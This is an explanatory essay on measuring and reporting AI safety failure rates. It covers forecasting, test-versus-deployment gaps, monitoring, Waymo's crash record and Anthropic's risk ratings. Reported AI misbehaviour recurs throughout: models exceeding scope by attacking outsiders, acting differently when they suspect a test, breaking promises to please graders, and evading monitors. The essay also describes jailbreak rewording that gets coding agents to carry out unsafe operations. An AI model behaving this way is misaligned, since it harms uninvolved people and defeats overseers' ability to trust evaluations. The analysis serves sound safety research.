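Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split the prompts into test and deployment sets, used each test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set, and compared the forecast with the actual value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all of which date from 2024 and have since been replaced.

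The forecasts extrapolated from tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to deployments with 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The average error was about five times smaller with 1,000 test prompts than with 100.

They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a straight line to the ten highest. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because the deployer may release a model that should be held back. The bell curve does worse because its shape depends mostly on the many harmless prompts in the middle, which provide little information about the few dangerous ones.

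The gap was wider for estimates of how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability, such as 50 percent. On average, the straight line was off by a factor of about 6 and the bell curve by a factor of about 4,500.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This can be calculated without sampling any answers, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and checked each answer for a telltale keyword. When no test prompt failed more than half the time but a deployment prompt did, the forecast gave the right warning in 75 percent of cases. That is good for a danger that the test itself did not show, but a deployer who relied on the forecasts would have missed the other quarter.

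Because the line depends on only ten prompts, a slightly different sample can change its slope. In the example above, if the worst prompt in 100 had a probability of 1 in 4.6 million instead of 1 in 100 million, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 72,000 instead of 1 in 2,400.

The deployments in the experiments were also at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. A chatbot with 10 million requests a day receives more than 3 billion a year, over 3 million times as many as a 1,000-prompt test. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to that scale because it would only need to be a little longer on a logarithmic axis. But a small distance on that axis can represent a very large increase in scale, and no experiment has compared a forecast that far out with the actual result.

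Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates, which take less computation, could replace the fixed sentences in such forecasts. In their test, they used 30 percent of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst of the remaining 70 percent, and the predictions were close. This was a much easier task, because the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first. The split was also random, so paraphrases of the same request probably ended up in both groups.

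### Why forecasts tend to be too high

Even a forecast that exactly matched the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds would often be too low. The chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63 percent when n is large. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points this out and explains why the straight-line method tends to err in the other direction. The paper divides the forecast's error into several parts, three of which matter most.

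Noise in the ten highest scores makes the forecast too high on average. This bias depends only on how many scores the method uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test, so it is the same for every model apart from a scaling factor. With ten scores and a deployment ten times the size of the test, the average excess is as large as the effect of making the deployment 2.2 times bigger. Part of the excess probably arises because the method fits a line for the share of prompts against the score and then reads it in reverse, which makes the score rise more steeply than a direct fit would.

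Curvature causes another part of the error. The forecast is too high if dangerous scores become rare faster than the straight line assumes, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at several measures on hundreds of thousands of real chatbot conversations and found very different curves. Forecasts of the highest score from a toxicity classifier were too high on average, because the true scores level off near their maximum while the line continues past it. Forecasts of another measure, the total improbability of the chatbot's reply, were too low.

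### Failures of a kind the test never included

The remaining part of the error is the most dangerous one. It appears when the deployment contains a rare group of high-risk prompts and the test happens to include none of them. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low. If the group makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that a test with M prompts misses it and a deployment with N prompts includes it is

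(1 − ε)ᴹ · [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

If a group makes up one in 100,000 requests, there is a 99 percent chance that a test of 1,000 requests will include none from that group and a deployment of 10 million will include at least one.

A better way of fitting the curve can't solve this problem. Suppose models A and B behave identically except on that group, where A always refuses and B always complies. If the test includes nothing from that group, the two models have the same elicitation probabilities on every test prompt, so any forecast based on those numbers is the same for both, even though B fails about 100 times a day and A doesn't. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a related result, that two distributions of scores can be nearly identical by common measures of distance and still differ by any chosen amount at the level of the worst prompt in N. A sufficiently pessimistic forecast would be high enough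 for B, but it would make A look equally dangerous.

The skeptics are therefore right about rare groups of prompts. For B, the exact probabilities from a thousand ordinary prompts reveal no more about the dangerous group than yes-or-no results do. Probabilities are more informative when the test includes prompts from that group and the model still refuses nearly every time, because they show how close it is to failing.

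*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* also describes a partial remedy, which is to fine-tune the model itself until the line forecasts its failures more accurately. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract it, and a rare few were attacks that a program had optimized. The training repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, used the test set to forecast failures in the deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error.

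At first, this often made models predictable by making them more dangerous on many prompts, since a high forecast is correct if the model really is that dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum then blocked every adjustment that would have increased the risk on any prompt. With that change, the squared error of the forecasts on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training against leaks reduced the error by a factor of less than 20, though it made the worst leaks about as improbable as the new method did.

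They obtained a similar improvement in a simulation where an agent crosses a grid with traps, but only after a further statistical correction to the forecasts. In both experiments, the training data included examples from the rare group, so the developers already knew the group existed. Schwarzer and Niekum say it is still unknown whether the method works for rare failures that arise naturally.

Developers can't forecast failures from a group of requests until they have identified the group. Red-teaming can do that, but Jones and colleagues warn that a deliberate search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. A deployer who has measured them on a million real requests needs to extrapolate only tenfold to cover the next 10 million, and that first million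 will include about ten requests from a group that makes up one in 100,000.

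## Whether test results carry over to deployment

The rule of three and the forecasts from the ten highest scores both assume that test requests come from the same distribution as the requests users will send. This is often false for language models, because testers write or collect the prompts, while users send whatever they like. A model can also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and developers may have trained it on similar tests.

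### Two kinds of request

Suppose a chatbot never fails on short questions but fails on one in 100 long documents. Nearly all the test requests are short questions, while one in five real requests is a long document.

| Kind of request | Share of test requests | Share of real requests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 99.999% | 80% | 0 |
| Long document | 0.001% | 20% | 1% |

A test of 30,000 requests has a 99.7 percent chance of finding no failures, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 10,000. That bound is correct for the test distribution, where the true rate is one in 10 million. But in deployment the rate is 0.2 × 0.01, or one in 500, which means 20,000 failures a day at 10 million requests a day. More tests of the same kind would only make the deployer more confident. A test of 3 million requests would still have a 74 percent chance of finding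 no failures, and the bound would then be one in a million.

Kaur considers the extreme case, in which all of a model's failures come from inputs that the test almost never samples but users almost always send. A test that finds no failures therefore puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment unless the tester adds an assumption that links the distributions of test and deployment inputs.

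One possible linking assumption is that no kind of request is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test. Then

failure rate in deployment ≤ w × failure rate in the test

If w is 3, a bound of one in 10,000 in the test becomes three in 10,000 in deployment. In the example, w is 20,000, so the bound is 2, which is useless because a probability cannot be above 1.

Testers who don't know the real mix of requests can test each kind separately. If 15,000 short questions and 15,000 long documents all produced no failures, the bound would be one in 5,000 for each kind and therefore for any mix of the two. (In the example, the long documents would produce about 150 failures, so the testers would find the problem.) They still need to know which kinds of request exist and to use test documents that resemble the real ones.

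### The distance between benchmarks and real requests

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity was based on the words that prompts share, and the other used a neural network to compare their meanings. On these measures, the benchmark prompts had similarities of 0.18 and 0.19 to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both doesn't make up for their difference from real use.

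Some distance between the benchmarks and ordinary conversations is unsurprising, since lists of harmful requests share a subject and ordinary conversations cover many. The figures also don't show whether the benchmarks make a model look too safe or too dangerous. A model probably gives harmful answers less often in ordinary use than on the benchmarks, but the benchmarks provide little evidence about failures on ordinary questions, such as bad medical advice.

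The comparison covers only ordinary use, but real traffic also includes deliberate attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests could be very different from ordinary questions and still resemble those attacks, as its designers intend. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to check this. Kaur knows of no public one and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

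Tests can also differ from deployment in conditions other than the prompts, and sometimes these make the test harsher. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had given it internet access and switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The nine runs are good evidence of what the model may do without those safeguards, but the 21 percent rate does not estimate how often it would fail with the safeguards on.

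### Refusals and actions

Even with the right mix of requests, a test can measure the wrong thing. Many safety tests count how often a model refuses. That works reasonably well for a chatbot, whose only output is its answer, but a coding agent can also run programs and change files.

Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, tested agents on 25 risky scenarios from a public benchmark, each with 30 unsafe operations. They ran every test in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A program then checked the commands and changed files to see whether the operation had taken place, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reply. Each test could end in a refusal, a failed attempt or an unsafe action.

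The researchers first asked for each operation directly, then presented it as a step in routine software testing, such as reproducing a crash. If the agent refused or failed, another AI model revised the request to address the problem.

Ge and colleagues report that agents refused 44 percent of direct requests when the operation came as code and 28 percent when it came as a written description. After the requests were reworded, the agents carried out 74 and 54 percent of the operations, respectively. The refusal averages don't match the paper's detailed results, which average about 34 and 52 percent for the 12 noncommercial combinations of agent and model. Comparing refusals of direct requests with operations carried out after rewording also changes both the request and the measure, so the effect of each can't be separated. Results for single agents are more informative.

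| Agent and form of the operation | Direct request: refused / failed / carried out | After rewording: refused / failed / carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.1, code | 17% / 3% / 80% | 2% / 1% / 97% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, description | 34% / 5% / 61% | 7% / 6% / 87% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter with a 7B model, code | 32% / 62% / 6% | 10% / 27% / 62% |

On direct requests, OpenCodeInterpreter refused nearly twice as often as Codex CLI, but Codex CLI carried out 14 times as many unsafe operations. Most of that difference arose because OpenCodeInterpreter often tried to comply and failed. Such failures are poor protection, because a better-worded request raised OpenCodeInterpreter's share of unsafe actions from 6 to 62 percent.

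Refusal rates can also change without a similar change in unsafe actions. In one experiment with GPT-4o, presenting the operations as software tests, without any later revision, cut refusals from 38 to 8 percent, but unsafe actions barely changed, from 60 to 61 percent. Adding the revisions then raised unsafe actions to 94 percent, while refusals fell only from 8 percent to zero. A tester who counted only refusals would have thought that the test framing reduced safety more than the revisions did, although the revisions accounted for nearly all of the increase in unsafe actions.

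### Models that suspect a test

Language models can detect signs that they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. Dijkstra's multiplication circuit, by contrast, gives the same product whether or not anyone is testing it.

In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorized actions against people unconnected to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that these actions caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common such behavior is. Each exercise gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often the model attacked an outsider instead.

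Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs. Among three later Anthropic models, the rate was 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 0 percent for Opus 5.5. (The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.) But the later Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs.

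The lower rates may mean that the later models are safer, or that they are just as dangerous as before when they believe a situation is real and behave well when they suspect a test. Suppose a model never fails when it recognizes a test and fails 60 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 2 percent of the test runs, its measured failure rate is 0.98 × 60, or about 59 percent. A successor that recognizes 99 percent of the runs, and is otherwise unchanged, has a measured rate of 0.6 percent. A second successor that recognizes no tests but fails one hundredth as often has the same measured rate. In similar situations outside a test, the first successor would fail 60 percent of the time and the second 0.6 percent.

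The models' written reasoning somewhat supports the hopeful reading. When the later Anthropic models held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. But a model that suspects its alignment is being tested could write the same thing. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

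A cautious tester could count only the runs in which the model shows no suspicion. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1 percent if the runs are independent. If the model had suspected a test in 270 of them, the other 30 would give a bound of 9.5 percent. This higher bound still assumes that the model always writes down its suspicions. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time, though the question may have prompted the idea. In a separate study, two Anthropic models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from deployment data when prompted.

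Anthropic also checks its models' internal activity for signs that they suspect a test. In 43 percent of the test transcripts it audited for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust a measured failure rate, or in which direction.

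The adjustment could go either way, because a model may behave worse if it believes its surroundings are fake. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were made up, so its 32 percent rate of attacking outsiders might be lower if it believed the results were real. But models can also mistake real situations for simulations, as Mythos 5 did in the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76 percent of its internal traffic showed signs of a model believing it was in a simulation. At 10 million requests a day, that share would be 76,000 requests. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

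### Training on the test

If developers train a model to refuse the 520 requests in AdvBench, its measured failure rate on them can fall to zero. The model may have learned to avoid the harm or just to refuse those phrasings. Kaur cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, another language, code or a role-play.

A model can also learn a more general tendency to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

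To test whether a model was following its developers or seeking reward, the researchers trained two copies of it on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when the leaders prefer finishing the task, and a reward-seeking model should break it more often when the grader rewards finishing the task.

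Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run. The early version broke a promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The effect of what the grader supposedly rewarded had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

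That run was meant to build ability and included no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents also mentioned honesty often, which probably made both copies more honest overall. Still, the growing gap is good evidence that this kind of training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks its grader wants.

Training on a test can both lower the measured failure rate and make a clean result weaker evidence. Suppose a developer has 100 acceptable models and 100 unsafe ones, and 90 of the acceptable models and 5 of the unsafe ones pass a test. The developer then trains all 200 models until every one passes. The training makes half of the unsafe models acceptable, but the other half learn only what the test rewards.

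| | Before training on the test | After training on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Models that pass | 95 | 200 |
| Unsafe models among those that pass | 5 (5%) | 50 (25%) |

The training has halved the number of unsafe models, but a model that passes the test is now five times as likely to be unsafe as one that passed before. Before the training, a pass lowered the chance that a model was unsafe from 50 percent to 5 percent. Now that chance is 25 percent with or without the test, so the likelihood ratio of a pass has risen from 1/18 to 1.

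Real training may fix more or fewer than half of the unsafe models. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training may only teach a reward-seeking model what its grader wants in one more setting. They cite preliminary evidence from an earlier experiment, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

Their own method can provide information that passing an ordinary test no longer does, because it measures how a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader. When the researchers deliberately trained models to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. But they also found that some models recognized a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user for that reason.

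### Tests from real use and tests kept secret

The most direct way to make a test resemble deployment is to draw its requests from real use, as OpenAI did when it replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks. A random sample of last month's requests reflects the real mix of short questions and long documents, even if nobody has thought to distinguish them. It also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

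Old requests can't represent new kinds of use, and a small share of those is enough to weaken a low bound. If a share δ of next month's requests is of a kind that last month's sample didn't include, and the sample gives an upper bound b, the failure rate next month is at most

(1 − δ) · b + δ

because in the worst case the model fails on every new request. With b at one in 10,000 and δ at 1 percent, this comes to about 1 percent, or 100 times the original bound. New requests are likely when a model gains new abilities, since users will try them out.

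When OpenAI replayed requests to an agent, it replayed only the final turn of each task, so Astra didn't have to deal with the consequences of its earlier actions. Replaying the whole task would require simulated tools whenever the real ones could do damage, and a model may notice the simulation, as Astra did in AISI's exercises.

Held-out tests, which developers keep out of training, can detect a model that has only memorized refusals to known prompts, because it will do worse on prompts it has never seen. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain such tests under controlled access, and that developers also report how much better new families of attack work than known ones. In the table of 200 models, a held-out test could expose any of the 50 remaining unsafe models that had only memorized the old test. It would be much less likely to expose a reward-seeking model, which can work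 out what an unfamiliar grader would probably reward.

Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use, even if the developer never sees the test prompts. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of a model through one test and releases whichever passes. If all 20 misbehave slightly too often, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

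### Evidence from deployment

A deployer can also release the model to a few users first, much as Rushby and colleagues proposed starting with a small fleet of aircraft. If a random 1 percent of users get a new version of the chatbot, it will answer 100,000 requests a day, or about 3 million in a month. A month without a failure would give an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, provided that someone would notice any failure. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the trial would produce about 10 failures a day, compared with 1,000 in a full release.

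Staged release doesn't require testers to predict what users will do. It also reduces the problem of a model behaving differently when it classifies a request as a test. If the model misclassifies some real requests as tests, the measured rate of bad behavior includes its responses to them. But the early users may not include any skilled attackers, or the attackers may wait until everyone has access. And when a single failure would be a disaster, a small release still carries some chance of an unacceptable outcome, though a lower one.

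Monitoring continues after the full release and can detect changes in use that no earlier test could have included. It measures real failures under real conditions, but only those the monitor catches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search of logs can miss a case. Before disclosing unauthorized access to real systems in July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It had missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four cases and no others as severe.

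Those records came mostly from tests and training, but a deployer who searches user traffic also needs to know how much the search misses. The larger scan found all four known cases. A scan that catches only 47 percent of such cases would have a 5 percent chance of finding all four (0.47⁴), so the result is compatible with missing about half of all cases. The evidence may be even weaker, because all four cases came from tests built by the same partner and probably resembled one another.

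A monitor may also review a failure without flagging it. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged one of the cases, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A deployer can check the monitor by having people review a random sample of the requests it did not flag. If they find no failures in 3,000 such requests, the rule of three implies that the monitor could still be missing nearly 10,000 of the chatbot's failures a day. The reviewers would need far larger samples to show that the monitor misses few failures.

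Developers will want to train the next version on the failures the monitor finds. That can make those failures rarer, but it also uses the monitor as a grader, so the next version may learn to avoid being flagged rather than to avoid failing. Keeping the human reviewers' findings out of training would leave the deployer with at least one measure the model has not been trained to satisfy.

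## Which safety claims a deployer can support

A deployer who has trained, tested and monitored a model still has to decide what to tell the public about it. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest. The example for the first three is the chatbot with 10 million requests a day. The fourth usually needs a proof, so its example is the agent that can delete files only through a small program.

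| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording the evidence permits | Usual overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| We observed no failures | The number of tests, the source of the requests, and a check that the grader recognizes failures | "We found no failures in 3,000 requests drawn at random from last month's traffic." | "The chatbot doesn't do this." |
| Fewer than the previous version | Results for both versions on the same requests, with the same grader | "On 100,000 of last month's requests, the old version failed ten times and the new one never did." | "The new version is safe." |
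| Below this rate, at this confidence, on these inputs | A random sample of those inputs, with its size fixed in advance | "At 95 percent confidence, the chatbot fails on fewer than one in 387,000 requests like last month's." | "Users will see fewer than one failure in 387,000 requests." |
| Cannot occur under these assumptions | A proof or a test of every case, plus separate evidence that the assumptions hold | "The agent can't delete files outside this folder as long as it has no other route to the disk." | "The agent can't delete your files." |

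Suppose the deployer has cut the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Showing that the new version fails less often takes fairly little testing. Over 100,000 requests each, the old version fails ten times on average and the new one will probably not fail at all. If the two versions were equally prone to fail, all ten failures would come from the old one in only about one in 1,000 such comparisons.

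The upper bound takes many more tests, and the deployer probably can't get it down to the true rate. If 3 million tests produced no failures, the bound would be one in a million. But a model that fails once in a million requests would fail three of those tests on average, and has only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Three failures would give a bound of one in 387,000, so the deployer could say that the chatbot fails fewer than 26 times a day, although the true average is 10.

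Most overstatements in the table come from leaving out a qualification. "Users will see fewer than one failure in 387,000 requests" omits the confidence level and the words "like last month's", so it becomes a guarantee about requests nobody has tested.

### How many tests each claim needs

Kaur calculated how many tests a model must pass before a developer can make a given claim. Each column in the table below assumes a different failure rate for an unsafe model and half that rate for an acceptable one.

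| What a clean result supports | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some upper bound, at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
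| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The first row promises very little. Ten clean tests already give an upper bound, but it is 26 percent.

The largest public benchmark that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. It can support every claim in the first column, the top two in the second, and only an upper bound in the other two columns. A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts supports different claims for different harms. If an unsafe model would fail on one prompt in 100, the developer can say that the odds have fallen by a factor of ten, a stronger claim, in Kaur's view, than any in current system cards. If an unsafe model would fail on one in 10,000, the developer can say only that the failure rate is below one in 174.

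Which column of the table applies depends on how often a model would have to fail before the deployer called it unsafe. The deployer should set this threshold before the test, because anyone who sets it afterwards can pick a column in which the result looks strong. For this reason, Kaur recommends that developers publish their harm categories, target rates and decision rules in advance.

### What to publish with a clean result

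Kaur also proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each kind of harm. The main ones are:

- the harm, the threat it stands for and the method of searching for it
- what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, and the number of answers per prompt
- how closely the results of related prompts resemble one another
- the upper bound on the failure rate
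- how often the same search succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and how often against an acceptable one
- how far the test prompts are from each kind of request in deployment
- how well new families of attack work
- the strongest claim that the test supports

The item about related prompts, such as those written from one template, can make a large difference. If n prompts come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the prompts are worth roughly

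n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the information in 520 prompts shrinks to that in about 153. This is an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting the smaller number into the Clopper-Pearson formula. Developers should instead calculate a second bound with a statistical model that includes the correlation.

If the harm is probably too rare for any feasible test to settle whether the safety claim is true, the developer should say so in the template and name the other evidence it relies on.

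Kaur's claim that developers already have all the data the template requires is optimistic, because it is hard to measure a search's success rate against acceptable models. But developers can count trials and failures without new research, and they rarely publish even those counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one result with exact figures for both, and none with information about correlation.

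### Claims that outsiders can check

Even a carefully worded safety claim is of limited use if readers can't check it. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante et al., October 2026) identified 56 safety claims about self-harm, violent content and bias in the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test 29 of them by prompting the models. Most of the others concerned parts of the system that users can't observe, or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.

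SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, had relevant prompts for 17 of the 29 claims. The researchers could test nine of those claims by checking whether the model refused.

Both models refused more than 95 percent of the 97 benchmark prompts. The researchers then reworded the prompts in seven ways, which gave 1,836 variants, and looked for cases in which a model refused the original but complied with the variant. Automated judges flagged 312 cases. People read these and found only 19 in which the variant was still a harmful request and the model had complied. Automated grading alone would have overstated the number of failures by a factor of 16. It may also have missed some failures, which would have gone unnoticed because people read only the flagged cases.

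Moshood and colleagues say the 19 failures contradicted six of the nine claims, but that depends on how one reads the claims. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 sometimes declines to answer questions it has enough information to answer, and adds that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The model refused a request for slurs against one ethnic group, but complied all five times with a reworded request about another group. If the quoted statement covers everything the model writes, the slurs refute it. But Anthropic was describing results on a particular test of bias, and the slurs don't contradict those results.

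Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity by naming the test and the rate in the same sentence. A claim about rates would also have been harder to refute, since the 19 failures came from at most about 1 percent of the variants. But developers can also make claims that are too hard to refute. One of the 56 claims was that models "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", which no single failure could contradict.

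### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its safety record with that of human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's September 2026 claim of 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82 percent. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Loupia finds the results promising but cautions that they depend on the method.

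The two figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, and that human drivers would have been in about 1,026 over the same miles. The first number is a count, but the second is an estimate, because no human drove those miles. The difference would disappear only if the estimate were 5.5 times too high. If it were 20 percent too high, the reduction would still be 78 percent.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the direction of the claim. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes is skeptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026) because data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on crashes by human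 drivers. That is a good reason to doubt the exact percentage, but errors in the data would have to change the ratio of the two rates by a factor of more than three to cancel the advantage.

The percentage reduction also depends on the kind of crash. It is 68 percent for the crashes in the IIHS study and 82 percent for injury crashes in Waymo's own analysis. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives Waymo's figure for serious crashes as 95 percent. A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one, so it should publish the results for every measure.

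Waymo can also support an upper bound on its injury crash rate. Its cars had 185 injury crashes in 271 million miles, so the rate is below one per 1.3 million miles at 95 percent confidence, for the mix of roads and conditions in which they drove. The rate may be different elsewhere. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the 68 percent figure, so good results in several cities don't guarantee a good result in the next one.

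By the end of November 2026, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them for a problem that had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The recalls are compatible with the 82 percent reduction, since a real defect can still cause few crashes. But they concern a risk that the average doesn't measure well. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, while one defect can affect a whole fleet of similar cars at once. If the conditions that expose the defect have been rare so far, the crash record is weak evidence of what will happen when they become common.

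### Anthropic's "very low" ratings

Waymo can count its crashes. A developer who wants to make a claim about catastrophes that have never happened has nothing to count. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company rates four such risks in words:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organization that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
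| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| A model helps people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| A model helps people make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

These ratings resemble upper-bound claims, but they have no numbers, so it's hard to say what evidence would refute them.

The sabotage rating rests partly on Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across many situations. Earlier models with similar training were widely used without showing warning signs of such goals. Simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them either, and Anthropic thinks the model would be bad at hiding them. Anthropic rules them out "with high but not perfect confidence". It makes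 a weaker claim about misbehavior that only unusual situations trigger, and assumes that some rare, undiscovered forms may exist.

According to the *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the rating on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent, which is not very low, would have had to choose it.

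Five employees at first gave some other answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four agreed that the chance was below 50 percent, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but noted that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. But it considered the evidence Anthropic had published for that conclusion inadequate. Most readers couldn't have worked this out for themselves, because Anthropic had shared the survey questions with METR privately.

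In August, Anthropic corrected another of its February risk ratings, from very low to low. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) identifies it as the rating for known weapons. Anthropic made the correction because, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the contractors who give feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody noticed.

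Anthropic had a model search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

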